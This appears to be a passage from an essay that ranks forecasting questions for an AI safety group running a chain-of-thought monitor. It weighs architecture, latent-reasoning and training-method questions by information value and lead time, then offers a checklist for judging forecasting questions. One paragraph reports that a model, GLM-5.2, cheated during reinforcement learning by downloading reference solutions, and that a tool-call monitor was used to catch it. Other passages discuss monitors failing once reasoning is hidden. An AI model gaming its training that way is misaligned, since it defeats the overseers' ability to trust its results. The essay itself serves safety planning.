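- Architecture: the group gives a 25% chance that the leading open-weight model will pass the 90% threshold. Designs are close to it already, but developers keep some attention so that models can look up exact details. A Yes would raise the target only to 45%, because hybrids still write out their reasoning.
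- Latent reasoning: the trend reaches 10 minutes around July 2028, which leaves less than six months for someone to run the test before the deadline. The group settles on 40%, and a Yes would raise the target to 70%. On Manifold, 16 traders gave a 65% chance of latent reasoning in the leading model by January 2029, in a copy from April 2026, but that question has a broader definition.
- Training method: nobody seems close to doing without human text, so the group gives this 5%. A Yes would raise the target to 80%.

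These numbers determine the probability after a No (p0) and the value of information in bits. The gain in the next table uses the same payoffs as before, which are 10 units or nothing for work on written reasoning and 4 units for methods that work for any kind of AI.

| Question | q | p1 | p0 | Information (bits) | Gain if the group could switch instantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent reasoning | 40% | 70% | 20% | 0.185 | 0.40 |
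| Training method | 5% | 80% | 38% | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| Architecture | 25% | 45% | 38% | 0.002 | 0 |

The latent-reasoning question is far ahead, but it resolves late. The group chose 10 minutes because it would stop trusting its monitor at that point, so the change matters from the day a company releases such a model. The test results might take another three months, which makes the lead time minus three months. The training question could resolve on a small research model, perhaps 24 months before a leading company used the method. For the architecture question, 12 months is a reasonable guess, because developers often show a design early. For example, *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Alibaba released a model with its next flagship's architecture in August 2026.

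The group still needs 18 months to produce results, and their value still falls to zero over the 24 months after the change.

| Question | Lead time | Value left | Alternative project after a Yes | Current project after a Yes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | 24 months | 100% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Latent reasoning | −3 months | 12.5% | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Architecture | 12 months | 75% | 3.0 | 5.5 | 0 |

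The training question ranks first once lead time is included, although it provides less than a seventh as much information. The ranking changes because a group can act on an answer only while there is still time to finish another project. For the latent-reasoning question, switching would be worthwhile only if a Yes arrived at least 12 months before the change.

With a lower threshold of five minutes, the answer would arrive about 373 days earlier on the current trend, giving a lead time of about nine months. The alternative project would then be worth 2.5 units, still less than 3. A Yes would also be weaker evidence, because models can do less in five minutes than in ten.

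Small-scale results would come even earlier. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and Grillo, October 2026) presented a method in which a model repeatedly refines a small set of hidden vectors in parallel before writing its answer. On two sets of coding problems, the model was about as accurate as one trained to write out its reasoning, and it began answering about 36 times sooner. Total throughput rose by only 9.2%, so the commercial advantage may be smaller than the 36-fold figure suggests. The group could ask whether a second team will get the same result on tasks other than coding, using a model with at least a billion weights.

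### What the group would do with each answer

| Question | After a Yes | After a No |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Nothing | Nothing |
| Latent reasoning | Warn users not to rely on the monitor alone, and publish which tasks it no longer covers | Hire another engineer for the monitor |
| Training method | Move most staff to methods that don't depend on written reasoning | Continue as before |

After a Yes on the training question, the group might monitor what models do instead of what they write. Z.ai already does something like this. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 sometimes cheated during reinforcement learning, for example by downloading the reference solution to a coding task. Z.ai added a filter that flagged suspicious tool calls and a separate language model that judged whether each one was a shortcut. This kind of monitoring could work even if the model's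 reasoning were unreadable.

The group should treat "Not known" differently from No. If nobody ran the time-horizon test, the group should keep its 40% estimate and find someone to run the test, but it has no reason to hire another engineer.

If the architecture question resolves Yes, the group should do nothing, because its estimate would rise only from 40% to 45% and it would switch only at 60%. This may be hard to accept when the news is full of claims that the transformer is finished. The group could first spend a few days checking its assumption on two Ai2 models, Olmo Hybrid and the earlier Olmo 3 7B, which Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* describes as almost identical except for their architecture. If the monitor works equally well on reasoning versions of both, the group can ignore the change.

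Events in October 2025 show the risk of reacting too fast. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (Scholak, 2025) describes the shock felt by the leader of a team that was "betting big on hybrid architectures" on learning that MiniMax had given up hybrids. Scholak published the post on October 30 and updated it the next day to include Moonshot's hybrid, Kimi Linear. In February 2026, companies were still releasing both full-attention and hybrid models. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists MiniMax M2.5, which kept full attention, on February 12, and the hybrids Qwen3.5 and Ling 2.5 on February 15 and 16.

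The monitoring group should drop the architecture question because the group would do the same thing after either answer. A group that studies attention heads should keep the question, and would probably put it first.

### A checklist for someone else's question

A researcher who finds a question on a forecasting site can usually judge it in ten minutes:

1. Write down what you would do after each answer. If the plans are the same, stop there.
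2. Compare the title with the criteria, and check that every possible answer has a rule.
3. Try to classify a hybrid, a looped model and a diffusion model using only the criteria.
4. Check that the named source already publishes the evidence the question needs.
5. Find out who decides, and what happens if the evidence never appears.
6. Estimate whether the answer can arrive before the change matters.
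7. Apply the criteria to the last two years of models.

The check on sources is easy to skip. Bosse and colleagues had an expert resolve a sample of questions, and three had no valid answer. One failed because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection, which the writer could hardly have foreseen. The other two relied on sources that didn't publish the required data, so checking the sources would have caught the problem.

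Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* is a live question on this subject that fails most of these checks. Its prices in a copy from May 9, 2026, were:

| Answer | Price |
|---|---|
| Yes, transformers scale the best | 7% |
| No, but transformers are still key | 50% |
| No, but the new technology is still a large foundation model, such as Mamba or diffusion | 5% |
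| No, a paradigm shift is needed, such as JEPA | 38% |

The title comes from an interview with Jerry Tworek, who said on leaving OpenAI that transformers were "pretty clearly not" the last technology for machine learning. The page contrasts his view with that of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who thinks that AGI probably needs one or two more breakthroughs but that large foundation models will be a key part of it.

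An AI wrote the criteria for a market with only Yes and No, so they don't explain how to choose between the three kinds of No among the actual answers. The page also gives the criteria "low weight" without providing any others. A resolver would have to rely mostly on the short answer labels.

Those labels overlap when applied to real models. Kimi K3 could count as a sign that transformers are still key, or it could be grouped with Mamba because of its linear-attention layers. LLaDA is a diffusion model built from transformer layers, so it fits two answers. JEPA, Yann LeCun's favored approach, trains a network to predict an abstract description of missing information instead of the information itself. Researchers often build such networks from transformer layers, so a successful one could count as a paradigm shift or as a sign that transformers are still key.

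The criteria rely on evidence from papers, developments at the major laboratories and statements by leading researchers about what AGI required. But Tworek and Hassabis already disagree, and the criteria don't specify whose opinion counts. They also don't define AGI or specify what happens if it hasn't arrived when the market closes in 2030. A trader who expects AGI in 2040 therefore can't work out what any of the four shares will pay.

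The timing is even worse for early warning, because the question is about what turned out to be necessary for AGI. Nobody can settle it until AGI exists, and by then the monitoring group would have no time left to prepare. Because AGI does not exist yet, we also learn nothing by applying the criteria to past models.

Even a correct answer wouldn't help the monitoring group choose a project, because "Transformers are still key" would cover both a model that reasons in plain English and one that uses Coconut's hidden loops. The 50% on that answer also comes from a market with nine traders and 127 mana of trades, worth a little over a dollar.

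Someone who likes the subject could instead ask how many of the mixing layers use attention in the model that ranks first on a named index on January 1, 2030. The possible answers could be all, some, none, or not known. The monitoring group would still need a separate question about whether people can follow that model's reasoning.
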